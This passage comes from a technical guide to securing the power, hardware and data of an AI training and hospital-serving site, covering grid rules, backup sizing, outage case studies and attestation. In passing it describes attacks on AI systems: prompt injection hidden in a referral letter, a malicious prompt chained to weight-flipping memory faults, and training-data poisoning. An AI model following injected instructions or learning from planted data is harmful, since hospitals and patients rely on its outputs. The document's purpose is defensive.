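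To compare the remedies, suppose the training chips at the example site alternate every second between drawing 40 and 20 megawatts.

- Software can fill the quiet second with dummy calculations. This needs no new equipment, but it wastes an average of 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day.
- Chip-level limits can restrict how fast power rises and falls, and keep it above a floor. A high floor also wastes energy, and slow increases can delay training.
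- Batteries or capacitors can store energy in the quiet second and release it in the busy one. Levelling the load at 30 megawatts means moving 10 megawatts for one second, which is only 2.8 kilowatt-hours.

Energy storage would have to charge and discharge 43,200 times a day. That would quickly wear out ordinary backup batteries, so capacitors suit the fastest swings better. In 2025 NVIDIA described power supplies for its GB300 systems that store 65 joules per chip and, by the company's own figures, cut peak grid demand by up to 30 percent. That much energy would cover a 500-watt gap for only about an eighth of a second, so slower swings need larger storage or one of the other methods. Choukse and colleagues recommend a combination.

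The operator also needs to plan for the end of a run. If training crashes, power demand may drop by 20 or 40 megawatts at once and not recover. A chip-level limit or a battery can make the drop gradual, but dummy calculations can't if the crash stops them too.

### Deliberate manipulation of demand

An attacker who controlled enough demand might try to cause such swings or disconnections on purpose. The Virginia events showed that thousands of megawatts of data-centre load can leave the grid within a minute or so, and the AISI tests showed that AI models can break into a hardened simulated network. Public records show no attack that combined the two, and the effect of such an attack on a grid is known only from models.

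Simulation studies differ on how easily an attacker could cause a blackout by manipulating electricity demand. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) found that switching large numbers of household appliances at the same time could cause blackouts. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Bing Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) included more of the protections that real grids have and found that a large blackout was much harder to cause. Neither paper modelled AI data centres, which concentrate much more demand under far fewer controls.

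SL2 still seems reasonable for the power control systems at a single 60-megawatt site, since an intruder there would mostly harm the operator and its hospitals. It would be too low for a supplier that can change UPS settings remotely at a hundred sites. In both cases, the most useful controls limit what any command can do. Examples are a cap on how fast the load may change, set in hardware that the training network can't reach, and a rule that two people must approve changes to protection settings.

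### The rules as they stand

For a site in PJM's region, NERC writes reliability standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and PJM sets conditions, also subject to FERC's approval, for using its part of the grid.

NERC had already issued recommendations to the industry in 2025, and found from the replies that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for them:

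1. Collect detailed data on how each computational load behaves, including its UPS settings and how fast its demand can change.
2. Study which faults could cause so much load to leave that the grid would break its planning criteria.
3. Treat growth, new settings or a new use of a site as changes that may require a fresh study.
4. Test sites before they enter service.
5. Make corrections so that ordinary faults don't interrupt supply to these customers, and work with them on staying connected.
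6. Install fault recorders, or get access to those that a site already has.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites and joint operating procedures.

Under the alert, these actions are not mandatory and there are no penalties for not taking them, although NERC's July update says that recipients "must implement" them. Recipients did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC sent the alert to grid companies, not data centres, so the example operator will hear about it only through questions from its utility.

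On 16 July, six days before the second Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026 and a work plan for the next set by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) cites a need for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". In August NERC (2026) published three new draft standards and two revised ones for comment. They cover connection studies, operating data, communications, protection and the recording of disturbances.

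The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more at 100 kilovolts or above, and they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

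NERC's first set contains no minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance, even though that is what failed in Virginia. NERC expects to add one in 2027. A draft paper from its working group suggests starting from a rule that Texas has already adopted, according to Texas RE, the regional reliability body there.

PJM's proposal would fill the gap sooner in its own region. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) explains that FERC told PJM in June it was concerned that PJM's tariff lacked rules for ride-through and ramp rates (how fast a site may raise or lower its demand). The November filing covers ride-through and leaves ramp rates for later.

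| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Minimum ride-through? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's alert | Issued in May, no penalties | No |
| NERC's first standards | Before FERC | No |
| PJM's tariff change | Before FERC, proposed start 16 January 2027 | Yes |
| NERC's next standards | Work plan due 1 March 2027 | Expected |

### Measuring and reporting energy use

The European Union has gone further on the third question. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use, water use, reused heat and other figures to a European database every year. The EU uses these figures to calculate measures such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If 50 of the example operator's 60 megawatts reach the servers, its PUE is 1.2. PUE doesn't measure whether the servers do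 useful work, so the dummy calculations described above would slightly improve it by adding to the computing energy.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's energy consumption, or an estimate of it, and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If the example operator trained its model for 90 days at an average of 54 megawatts, it would record 116,640 megawatt-hours. The data-centre rule does not cover a site in Virginia, but the AI Act's requirement can still apply if the operator offers its model in the EU.

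Neither report is evidence of security. An annual total can't show whether the generators start or how the site reacts to a dip.

### Working through the 60-megawatt site

Suppose that the example operator's site is already running, somewhere in PJM's region.

At 60 megawatts, the site meets the size threshold in the proposed rules, so whether it is covered depends on the voltage of its grid connection. It is covered at 138 kilovolts but not at 34.5. The operator should check the voltage with the utility. It should not rely on older summaries of the rules, because NERC's spring draft had lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts.

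The draft registration rules that Wharton presents distinguish the entity that "owns and maintains" a site from the one that operates it. The landlord is clearly the owner, but it is less clear who operates the site, since the landlord runs the generators and the example operator runs the servers. The landlord and the operator should settle this in the lease before a regulator asks. If FERC accepts PJM's proposed start date, the site would have to comply by 16 January 2028 or one year after it begins commercial operation, whichever is later.

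**How much battery energy does it need?** Carrying the full load for five minutes, which allows for a failed first attempt to start the generators, takes

60 MW × 5/60 h = 5 MWh

The operator should install about 6.6 megawatt-hours of batteries to allow for a 5 percent conversion loss and aging to 80 percent of original capacity. The batteries must also deliver the full 60 megawatts, so a 6.6-megawatt-hour battery built to discharge over an hour would be inadequate because it would supply only about 6.6 megawatts.

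The plan in the scoping table was to pause training during an outage and power only the 6 megawatts that serve hospitals. For five minutes, that takes just 0.5 megawatt-hours. But if the site drops training at every dip, it removes 54 megawatts from the grid, which is exactly the behaviour that PJM wants to stop. The operator can resolve the conflict with a delay. It keeps everything running for the first ten seconds, then sheds training only if the grid hasn't returned:

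60 MW × 10 s + 6 MW × 290 s ≈ 0.65 MWh

This is still far below 5 megawatt-hours, but the batteries must be able to supply 60 megawatts during those ten seconds, and that power requirement may well determine their size.

**Which ride-through settings should it request?** PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September and subject to revision, gives these minimum times for staying connected:

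| Voltage compared with normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so a site that met this draft would have stayed connected through each of the six. The operator should check the filed version and its utility's own rules, which may be stricter, then ask the landlord for the following:

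- No transfer to backup merely because of the number of dips. If the equipment can't work without a counter, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.
- Automatic return. Once the voltage is back to normal, the site must draw at least 90 percent of its earlier load within two seconds, which here means 54 megawatts. Below half of normal voltage, the batteries may carry as much of the load as necessary in the meantime.
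- Protection against high voltage that measures at least one full cycle before it acts, so that a brief spike doesn't trigger a transfer.
- No transfer while frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and 299 seconds of tolerance beyond that, down to 57.0 and up to 61.8.

If the landlord has diesel rotary units that need a manual return, those units will probably need new controls or replacement. An exemption lets cooling equipment trip when voltage falls below 35 percent of normal, but the operator still has to restart it before the chips overheat.

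**Which records count as evidence?** NERC's alert suggests testing a site with its computing equipment running, at full load and at no load, and with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal. These are useful tests, but they only reach the edges of the range in which a site must run normally anyway. The voltage in Virginia fell to 25 percent. The operator therefore needs several records, each for a different claim:

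| Record | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated export of settings from every UPS | The site has the requested settings | Whether the equipment follows them |
| Full-load test at 90% and 110% voltage | The site runs normally at those voltages | Deep dips |
| Manufacturer's test at 25% voltage | One unit of that model survives | The whole site, with cooling |
| Fault-recorder trace of a real dip | The whole site's response to that dip | Deeper or repeated dips |
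| 48-hour generator run at 6 MW, starting with training at full power | The hospital service survives a two-day outage | Ride-through |

The fault-recorder trace is the most persuasive of these for the grid, because it shows what the whole site did in a real disturbance. The operator can't schedule a disturbance, so it should make sure a recorder is running and that the lease gives it a copy of the data. A firmware update to the UPS units, or a switch from ordinary computing to AI training, can change the site's response and make earlier records out of date.

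## The hardware and data-centre layer

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre ends up as heat, so a site with perfect backup power can still fail within minutes if its cooling stops. The example operator has to plan for cooling failure as well as the theft in its scoping table, where a technician with a valid badge takes drives that hold the weights.

### The building

Batteries carry the servers through a short power cut, but chillers usually stop and may take several minutes to restart. A tank of cold water can cool the servers until then. Suppose the tank must cool the 6 megawatts of servers that the hospitals need for five minutes, and the water is allowed to warm by 10°C. The servers give off 1,800 megajoules in that time, and each tonne of water absorbs about 42 megajoules, so the tank has to hold about 43 tonnes. The pumps need battery power too, but they are on the landlord's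 equipment list, so the operator may not have thought to ask about them.

The energy plan called for 6.6 megawatt-hours of batteries. One overheating lithium-ion cell can ignite the next, and a gas that smothers an ordinary electrical fire may not stop the spread, because the cells keep producing heat. Firefighters therefore use a lot of water, which ruins servers. Building a fire-resistant wall between the batteries and servers in advance mostly removes the need to choose between fighting the fire and protecting the servers.

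Guards, fences and cameras stop intruders but do little about people who are allowed in, such as technicians. The operator also needs locked server cabinets, escorts for maintenance staff, and encrypted drives whose keys are stored elsewhere, so that someone who steals a drive cannot read it.

A data centre with two network contracts may still depend on a single physical route, because telecoms companies often lease space in the same ducts. One excavator can then cut both connections. The operator should ask each company for a map of its route and compare the maps.

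Small industrial computers called controllers open valves, start generators and set fan speeds. Many accept commands in protocols such as Modbus and BACnet, whose original versions could not check who had sent a command. An intruder who reached the controllers' network could shut the site down by switching off the chillers, without touching a server. The landlord should keep the controllers on a separate network, let maintenance firms connect only for booked sessions, and employ people who can run the plant by hand.

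### Redundancy classes and the arithmetic behind them

Two rating systems describe how much spare equipment a data centre has. EN 50600 is a series of European standards, and the international series ISO/IEC 22237 is based on it. The Uptime Institute, a private company, certifies sites against its own four tiers, which correspond only roughly to the levels in the standards.

| Design | EN 50600, ISO/IEC 22237 | Uptime | When a part fails or needs maintenance |
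|---|---|---|---|
| One path, no spares | Class 1 | Tier I | The service stops |
| One path, spare components | Class 2 | Tier II | A spare pump takes over, but work on the shared path stops the service |
| More than one path | Class 3 | Tier III | Staff can service any part without a stop, but a sudden fault may still cause one |
| Fault-tolerant | Class 4 | Tier IV | The service continues through a single fault |

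The European series treats power, cooling and cabling in separate parts, so the operator should ask for the class of each. Uptime certifies design drawings separately from finished buildings, so the operator should also ask which of the two an Uptime certificate covers. Neither system rates the software that runs on the servers.

Availability is the share of time for which something works:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

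A chiller that breaks down twice a year and takes 44 hours to repair each time is available about 99 percent of the time. Parts combine like the layers of the stack when they all have to work (in series) and like safeguards when any one of them is enough (in parallel). Most plants use both arrangements.

Suppose the hospital servers need two such chillers running at any time, and the chillers fail independently.

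- Two chillers and no spare: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, or about 174 hours of failure a year.
- Three chillers, any two of which are enough (engineers call this N+1): 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997, or 2.6 hours.
- Two separate pairs, either of which is enough (2N): 1 − 0.0199² ≈ 0.9996, or 3.5 hours.

N+1 has slightly higher availability and needs one chiller fewer, but its three chillers feed the same pipe. If the pipe and its valves are available 99.95 percent of the time, N+1 is down for 7 hours a year. If each pair in the 2N design has its own pipe of the same quality, 2N is down for 3.6 hours. This is why the upper classes require separate paths as well as spare machines. The calculation should also include any controller that runs both pairs, since it too is a shared point of failure.

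Average availability also doesn't show how long a single failure can last. Sales material often gives a figure of 99.982 percent for Tier III, although Uptime dropped such figures from its standard years ago. A service that was down for 95 days would need more than 1,400 years without another outage to reach that average.

### The South Korean government fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, South Korea. All 709 government systems at the site stopped, and some government services were down for 95 days. Workers had been moving the batteries to the basement to make a fire less dangerous. The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan for rebuilding the government's computing infrastructure, includes an interview with a former official of the centre,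 who recalled that it opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement and put batteries in the server rooms after introducing a government cloud in 2012.

State auditors traced the fire to how the centre had the work done. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the contractors passed the job through an illegal subcontracting chain to two firms that were not registered for electrical work. These firms took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The centre learned in August that outside workers were coming but did not check who they were.

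The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official turned away a fire safety inspection five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone. Escorting the inspector could have protected secrets while still allowing the safety check. The inspection might not have prevented the fire, though. Shin and Son's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon* describes a fire that started at another data centre in the same city a day after an emergency inspection there.

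When the incident began, the centre had no permit system to keep anyone from touching a rack until someone had confirmed that it was de-energised. Recovery then suffered because none of the centre's systems ran at two sites at once. The National AI Strategy Committee found that the centre had refused a tenant's request for disaster recovery in April 2024, pending a policy decision. The centre's emergency manual also lacked target times for recovery. Staff therefore began with the worst-damaged rooms, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return.

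The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies permanently lost files saved on a shared drive, which was too large and slow for an external backup. The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44 million) by market value, or 107 billion won by replacement cost. A study for the auditors, which included costs to society, put it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million at the same exchange rate). The operator should use the wider measure in its own estimates, because hospitals would bear most of the cost of an outage and a count of burnt equipment would omit their losses.

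### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage that began late on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia involved no broken equipment. It disrupted DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the outage to the automatic management of DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses.

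1. A planning program regularly wrote new lists of addresses for the database.
2. Three copies of a second program, each in a different group of data centres, put the lists into effect.
3. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, and it did not check again.
4. Another copy applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. Meanwhile the slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one, so the clean-up deleted the list in use.
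5. The database now had no addresses, and none of the three copies could repair the record.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them, and it collapsed under the load of reconnecting to them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service, and engineers had to turn off automatic failover to restore it. Callers to companies using AWS's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence.

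AWS's automation lacked a second check at the moment of writing and a rule against deleting a list in use. Running three copies of the automation in three places would have protected AWS against a broken machine, but all three could change the same record. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw and added a test of the recovery process.

Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones for hours, so the example operator could not have relied on renting extra servers when something broke. Some dependencies also crossed regions. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use one common type of login to run queries in AWS's data warehouse, because the product looked up user groups in Virginia.

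### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged structures and disrupted power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

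AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, customers can switch to another. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans therefore failed. A separation of 100 kilometres is ample for a fire or a flood, but a country at war needs to plan for greater distances.

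The first reports were too optimistic. Chan described the disruption in March as localised and limited, with repairs making progress, but a second Bahraini zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports AWS's announcement on 15 September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones.

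Customers were responsible for keeping a copy of their data in another region, and those who lost data had not done so. Fences or guards would not have helped them. Most customers resumed work elsewhere, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

### Parts, firmware and shared accelerators

A sound building can still contain compromised machines. What an attacker can do to them depends on the kind of access he or she has. The survey by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguishes four levels, which apply to the example site as follows:

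| Access | What it allows | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software | Sending requests to the service | Hospital staff, or a thief with a stolen login |
| Privileged software | Controlling the operating system or its host | The operator's administrators |
| Digital hardware | Running programs beside the model and measuring the machine | Researchers with accounts on the training cluster |
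| Physical hardware | Opening the case | The landlord's technicians, repair firms, shippers |

Attackers can combine weaknesses at different levels. Banerjee and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to one area of memory, and the repeated access changes model weights stored nearby. Because of such combinations, a table that lists risks separately may underestimate what a remote user can reach.

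The manufacturer and everyone who handles a server before delivery also have access to it. People who sell counterfeits usually do it for money. In 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida dealer to more than six years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which reached hospitals and the military. Much of it was old or used hardware made to look like newer models. Random inspection is much better at detecting this kind of fraud than at detecting a spy who alters one server on its way to a customer. Suppose a site has 4,000 servers and the operator opens 300 at random. The operator has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one counterfeit if 40 servers contain counterfeit parts, but only a 7.5 percent chance of finding a single server altered by a spy.

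The operator should run quick checks on every server and slower ones on a sample. It can compare all serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and some manufacturers supply a signed list of the parts each machine contained when it left the factory. It can then open and photograph the sampled servers.

Firmware is the software built into a component. Almost every server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. An intruder who takes over this controller can control the server, and reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove them. The operator should put these controllers on a separate network, accept only signed firmware updates, and record the firmware version on every machine.

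Isolation matters wherever people who don't trust each other use the same accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A container is a package of software that shares the host's operating system, so a single flaw in that system may let one customer's program reach another's. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes the barrier stronger. The example operator has no other tenants, but its researchers could share machines with the hospital service, and hospitals share accelerators with one another. The operator should keep research jobs off the hospital servers and clear accelerator memory between jobs. Any code the agent writes should run in a separate virtual machine.

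### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

Secure boot restricts which software a machine can start. A small program fixed in the chip at manufacture uses a stored key to check the maker's signature on the next program. If the signature is valid, that program starts and checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Secure boot blocks unsigned software, but it allows an old version with a known flaw if the signature is valid and the maker hasn't revoked it.

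Attestation gives someone else proof of what the machine started. For a server that is about to receive the weights, it works like this:

1. Before each program starts, the previous one computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the code. A security chip adds the fingerprint to a running record: new record = hash(old record, fingerprint). Software cannot take an entry out again without restarting the machine.
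2. The operator's verification server, on separate hardware, sends the machine a random number.
3. The security chip signs the record and the number with a private key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The verification server checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the number is the one it just sent, and that the record matches a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

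The accelerators need the same check because they have their own firmware. The operator should run the verification itself so that it doesn't have to take the landlord's word. The list of approved versions needs regular maintenance because every firmware update changes the fingerprints. A tired administrator may start approving whatever the machines report, and the check would then no longer detect tampered firmware.

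Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software can't read, so an administrator who controls the host sees only encrypted data. The H100 was NVIDIA's first accelerator to support this. It encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator, but not its own memory, which sits inside the chip package and is hard to tap.

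The host can still switch the protected machine off and see when data moves and how much. The protection also depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret. Encrypting the memory does not correct a badly written agent, so an instruction hidden in a referral letter is just as effective as it would be on an unprotected machine.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security and a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights eighth.

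### Weaknesses published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have broken some of these protections. In July 2025, a University of Toronto team published GPUHammer, and the security firm Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a flaw in the software that connects containers to NVIDIA's accelerators. The security firm Eclypsium had already found a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller firmware, which many server makers use. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail in October 2025, and researchers at the German research centre CISPA published StackWarp in January 2026.

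| Weakness | What the researchers showed | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Repeated memory access changed bits on an NVIDIA A6000; one changed bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% | Running a program on the same card | NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which costs some memory and up to 10% of speed |
| NVIDIAScape | A program in a container could take over the host | Running one's own container on the machine | NVIDIA released a corrected version |
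| MegaRAC | An attacker could bypass the login and control the server | A network connection to the controller | AMI issued a fix, which server makers had to pass on |
| TEE.fail | Secret keys read from protected Intel and AMD machines, then used to forge attestation, including for NVIDIA accelerators | Physical access, administrator rights, equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel and AMD said that such physical attacks are outside what the feature promises to stop |
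| StackWarp | Interference with a protected virtual machine on AMD processors, for example to get past a login | Administrator control of the host | AMD updated the processor's microcode |

For the example operator, the access an attack requires matters more than how alarming its result is. GPUHammer only works if the attacker can run code on the same card, and the Toronto team saw no changed bits on the other two models it tested, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The container flaw would matter a lot if researchers and hospitals shared machines. The MegaRAC flaw is dangerous if the management network can be reached from anywhere else. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025.

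TEE.fail is the hardest to deal with at a leased site, where a landlord's technician has the physical access it needs. Forged attestation could cause the verification server to release the key to the weights. The technician would also need administrator rights, so it helps if no one person has both those rights and physical access. Other defences are locked cabinets, sensors that record every opening, and a second person present when anyone works on a machine's memory. Operators that use attestation still need these measures, because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack.

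### Cloud flaws that customers cannot see

After the fire in Daejeon and the strikes in the Gulf, the example operator will want a second site, and renting from a cloud provider is probably the cheapest way to get one. The operator would then depend on software it can't inspect. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (2026), examines what customers learn about flaws in such software.

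A flaw found in an ordinary product usually gets a CVE identifier, a public number that anyone can look up. Cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers, with nothing for customers to install, and they don't disclose all of these flaws. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue identifiers for critical ones, but each provider decides for itself what is critical. A flaw without an identifier can't be added to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. The MegaRAC flaw was eligible for it because it had an identifier, but an equally serious flaw in a cloud provider's own systems might never get one.

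A customer might still need to act on a flaw that the provider has already fixed, although providers could fairly object that a notice about it only adds to the noise. If the flaw exposed stored keys for a month, the customer would want to replace its keys and check that month's logs. It would also want to know whether the provider keeps making the same kind of mistake.

Clouds often share open-source components, but the Atlantic Council finds no process for checking whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others. Its example is NVIDIAScape, a flaw that affected customers whichever provider they used. The Council also warns that newer AI-focused clouds may have less mature security, and that the shortage of AI chips may tempt customers not to ask about it.

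AWS commits to publishing a summary after major outages and keeping it available for at least five years. Its account of the October outage is detailed enough for other engineers to learn from. No such commitment covers every security flaw, so the operator has to negotiate a contract that requires notice of any flaw that could have exposed its data, including the dates of exposure, whether or not the operator needs to act.

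### Accepting the leased site

The operator needs spare capacity in case some hospital servers fail or the whole building is lost. If some servers fail, training servers in the same building can take over, as long as they are the same type and a few already have the model loaded. If the building is lost, only the second site helps. The scoping table has no row for losing the building, and the operator should add one.

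South Korea's new plan offers a starting point for the target. It sorts government systems by how quickly they must return:

| Class | Example | Target time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | Immediately to 1 hour | Two sites running at once |
| A2 | Disease-control information | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system at a second site |
| A3 | Budget and accounting | 1 to 5 days | Copied data, restored on other servers |
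| A4 | Agency websites | None given | Backups stored elsewhere |

The hospitals can work without the agent for a while, so A2 fits. The task force behind the plan recommended keeping at least 20 percent of an A2 system ready, which for the operator means 1.2 of its 6 megawatts. The hospitals would have to agree beforehand which requests go first. Copying the 800 gigabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 11 minutes, but getting servers takes longer. One task-force member objected that 12 hours was too slow for a cloud system but hard to meet if an agency first had to buy servers through government procurement. The 12-hour target is therefore realistic only if the operator has already reserved the machines, and given the AWS outage, it should keep them running.

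The plan also requires agencies that have a recovery system to run a live recovery drill at least once a year. This follows the example of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning. The operator can run its first drill before the service opens and later ones at agreed times. It should not start with an unannounced power cut while hospitals are connected.

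Before it signs for the site, it should go through the following list with the landlord.

| Area | Accept when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The operator may attend tests, inspect the plant and copy the records | Clause in the lease |
| Contract | The landlord names every subcontractor in advance, and nobody works on a battery rack before a second person confirms that it is dead | Licences; signed permit for each job |
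| Contract | The fire service may inspect the server halls and has current building plans | Inspection report; receipt for the plans |
| Contract | The landlord reports break-ins, and flaws in its control systems, within 24 hours | Clause in the lease; a test call |
| Test | The hospital servers stay cool for five minutes with the chillers off | Temperature log at full hospital load |
| Test | The service continues while staff shut down each power, cooling and network path in turn | Signed record for each path |
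| Test | Staff run the cooling by hand for an hour with the controllers disconnected | Record with names and times |
| Test | A hired team with a valid badge fails to remove a drive unnoticed | The team's report |
| Test | A server with unapproved firmware doesn't receive the key to the weights | Log of the refusal |
| Logs | Every door and cabinet opening matches a work order | A year of records, with a copy the landlord can't alter |
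| Logs | Every server's serial number and firmware version is on the approved list | Manufacturer's confirmation; monthly comparison |
| Spare capacity | Cooling has a spare chiller and a second pipe | Drawings checked against the building |
| Spare capacity | Standby servers at the second site are running and can read the latest backup | Timed drill, finished within 12 hours |

The landlord may reasonably negotiate over many of these, such as the 24 hours or the length of the manual cooling test. If the landlord refuses the first one, the operator should look for another site, because it would have no way to check the rest.

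## The data layer

Attestation can confirm that a server is running approved software, but that software will still process poisoned data. The example operator depends on two bodies of data that need almost opposite treatment. Most of its training data comes from the public web, so secrecy hardly matters and the main risk is tampering. The hospital records that its agent looks up form a much smaller body of data, but they are confidential and change every hour.

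### From collection to deletion

Training changes the model's weights, and what the model learns stays there until someone trains it again. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected examples, done after the main one. Retrieval doesn't change the weights; when a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question.

| Stage | Asset | Threat | Control |
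|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Web pages, purchased batches | Someone plants or swaps content before collection | Record of each source; quarantine |
| Cleaning | Filters and the filtered data | A changed filter lets planted text through | Second person approves filter changes |
| Labelling | Labels and instructions for labellers | A careless or bribed contractor mislabels examples | Two people label a sample independently |
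| Training | The final dataset | Someone alters it after approval | Signature check before the run |
| Fine-tuning | Selected questions and answers | A few planted examples | People read every example |
| Retrieval | Hospital records, reference documents | The wrong person sees a record; someone adds a false document | Permission check at each request; few people may add documents |
| User logs | Questions, answers, records opened | Theft; reuse as training data without checks | Short retention, separate storage |
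| Deletion | Every remaining copy | A forgotten backup survives | List of copies; destruction of encryption keys |

Fine-tuning data is small enough for people to read, unlike pretraining data. At a minute each, one person can read 10,000 examples in about a month of full-time work.

Logs are easy to overlook because they are a by-product. The agent's log contains the doctor's question, parts of the patient's record and the answer, so a thief may be able to get the information they want from the log alone. If the operator trains its next model on the hospitals' corrections, the log also becomes training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends the same security standards for such feedback as for any other training data.

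To delete a patient's record, the operator has to remove it from the store, the search index, the logs and the backups. Encrypting each hospital's data with a separate key can make deletion easier, because destroying the key when a contract ends makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten copies. RAND lists decommissioning among the controls for both the design phase and operation, which is sensible because separate keys are much harder to add later.

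Neither method works on a record that the operator has used for training, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model. The example operator therefore keeps patient records out of training.

### What a signature proves

A provenance record for a purchased batch of data states who sold it, where the seller got it, when it arrived and what the operator has done to it since. Hashes, the same short fingerprints that identify approved firmware, make the record hard to falsify:

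1. The supplier computes the batch's hash and signs it with a private key.
2. The operator downloads the batch to an isolated machine, computes the hash again and checks the signature. If either check fails, it discards the batch.
3. Staff test the batch for malicious files and planted text before they approve it.
4. Anyone who cleans or relabels the batch saves the result as a new version, signs it and notes which version it came from.
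5. Before training starts, software checks every signature again and stops the run if one fails.

The NSA recommends a ledger that people can add to but not edit. If a supplier later reports a problem with its March batch, the operator can use the ledger to find every model it trained on that batch.

A valid signature proves that the data is what the supplier signed, as long as nobody has stolen the supplier's key. It doesn't prove that the data was sound to begin with. If the supplier collected 250 planted documents before signing, every later check will still succeed. Agencies from eight countries made the same point in March 2026 in guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Data that nobody has tampered with can also be unsuitable. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla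 and Radeljić, 2025) mentions medical imaging models that learned mostly from light-skinned patients and performed worse on darker skin.

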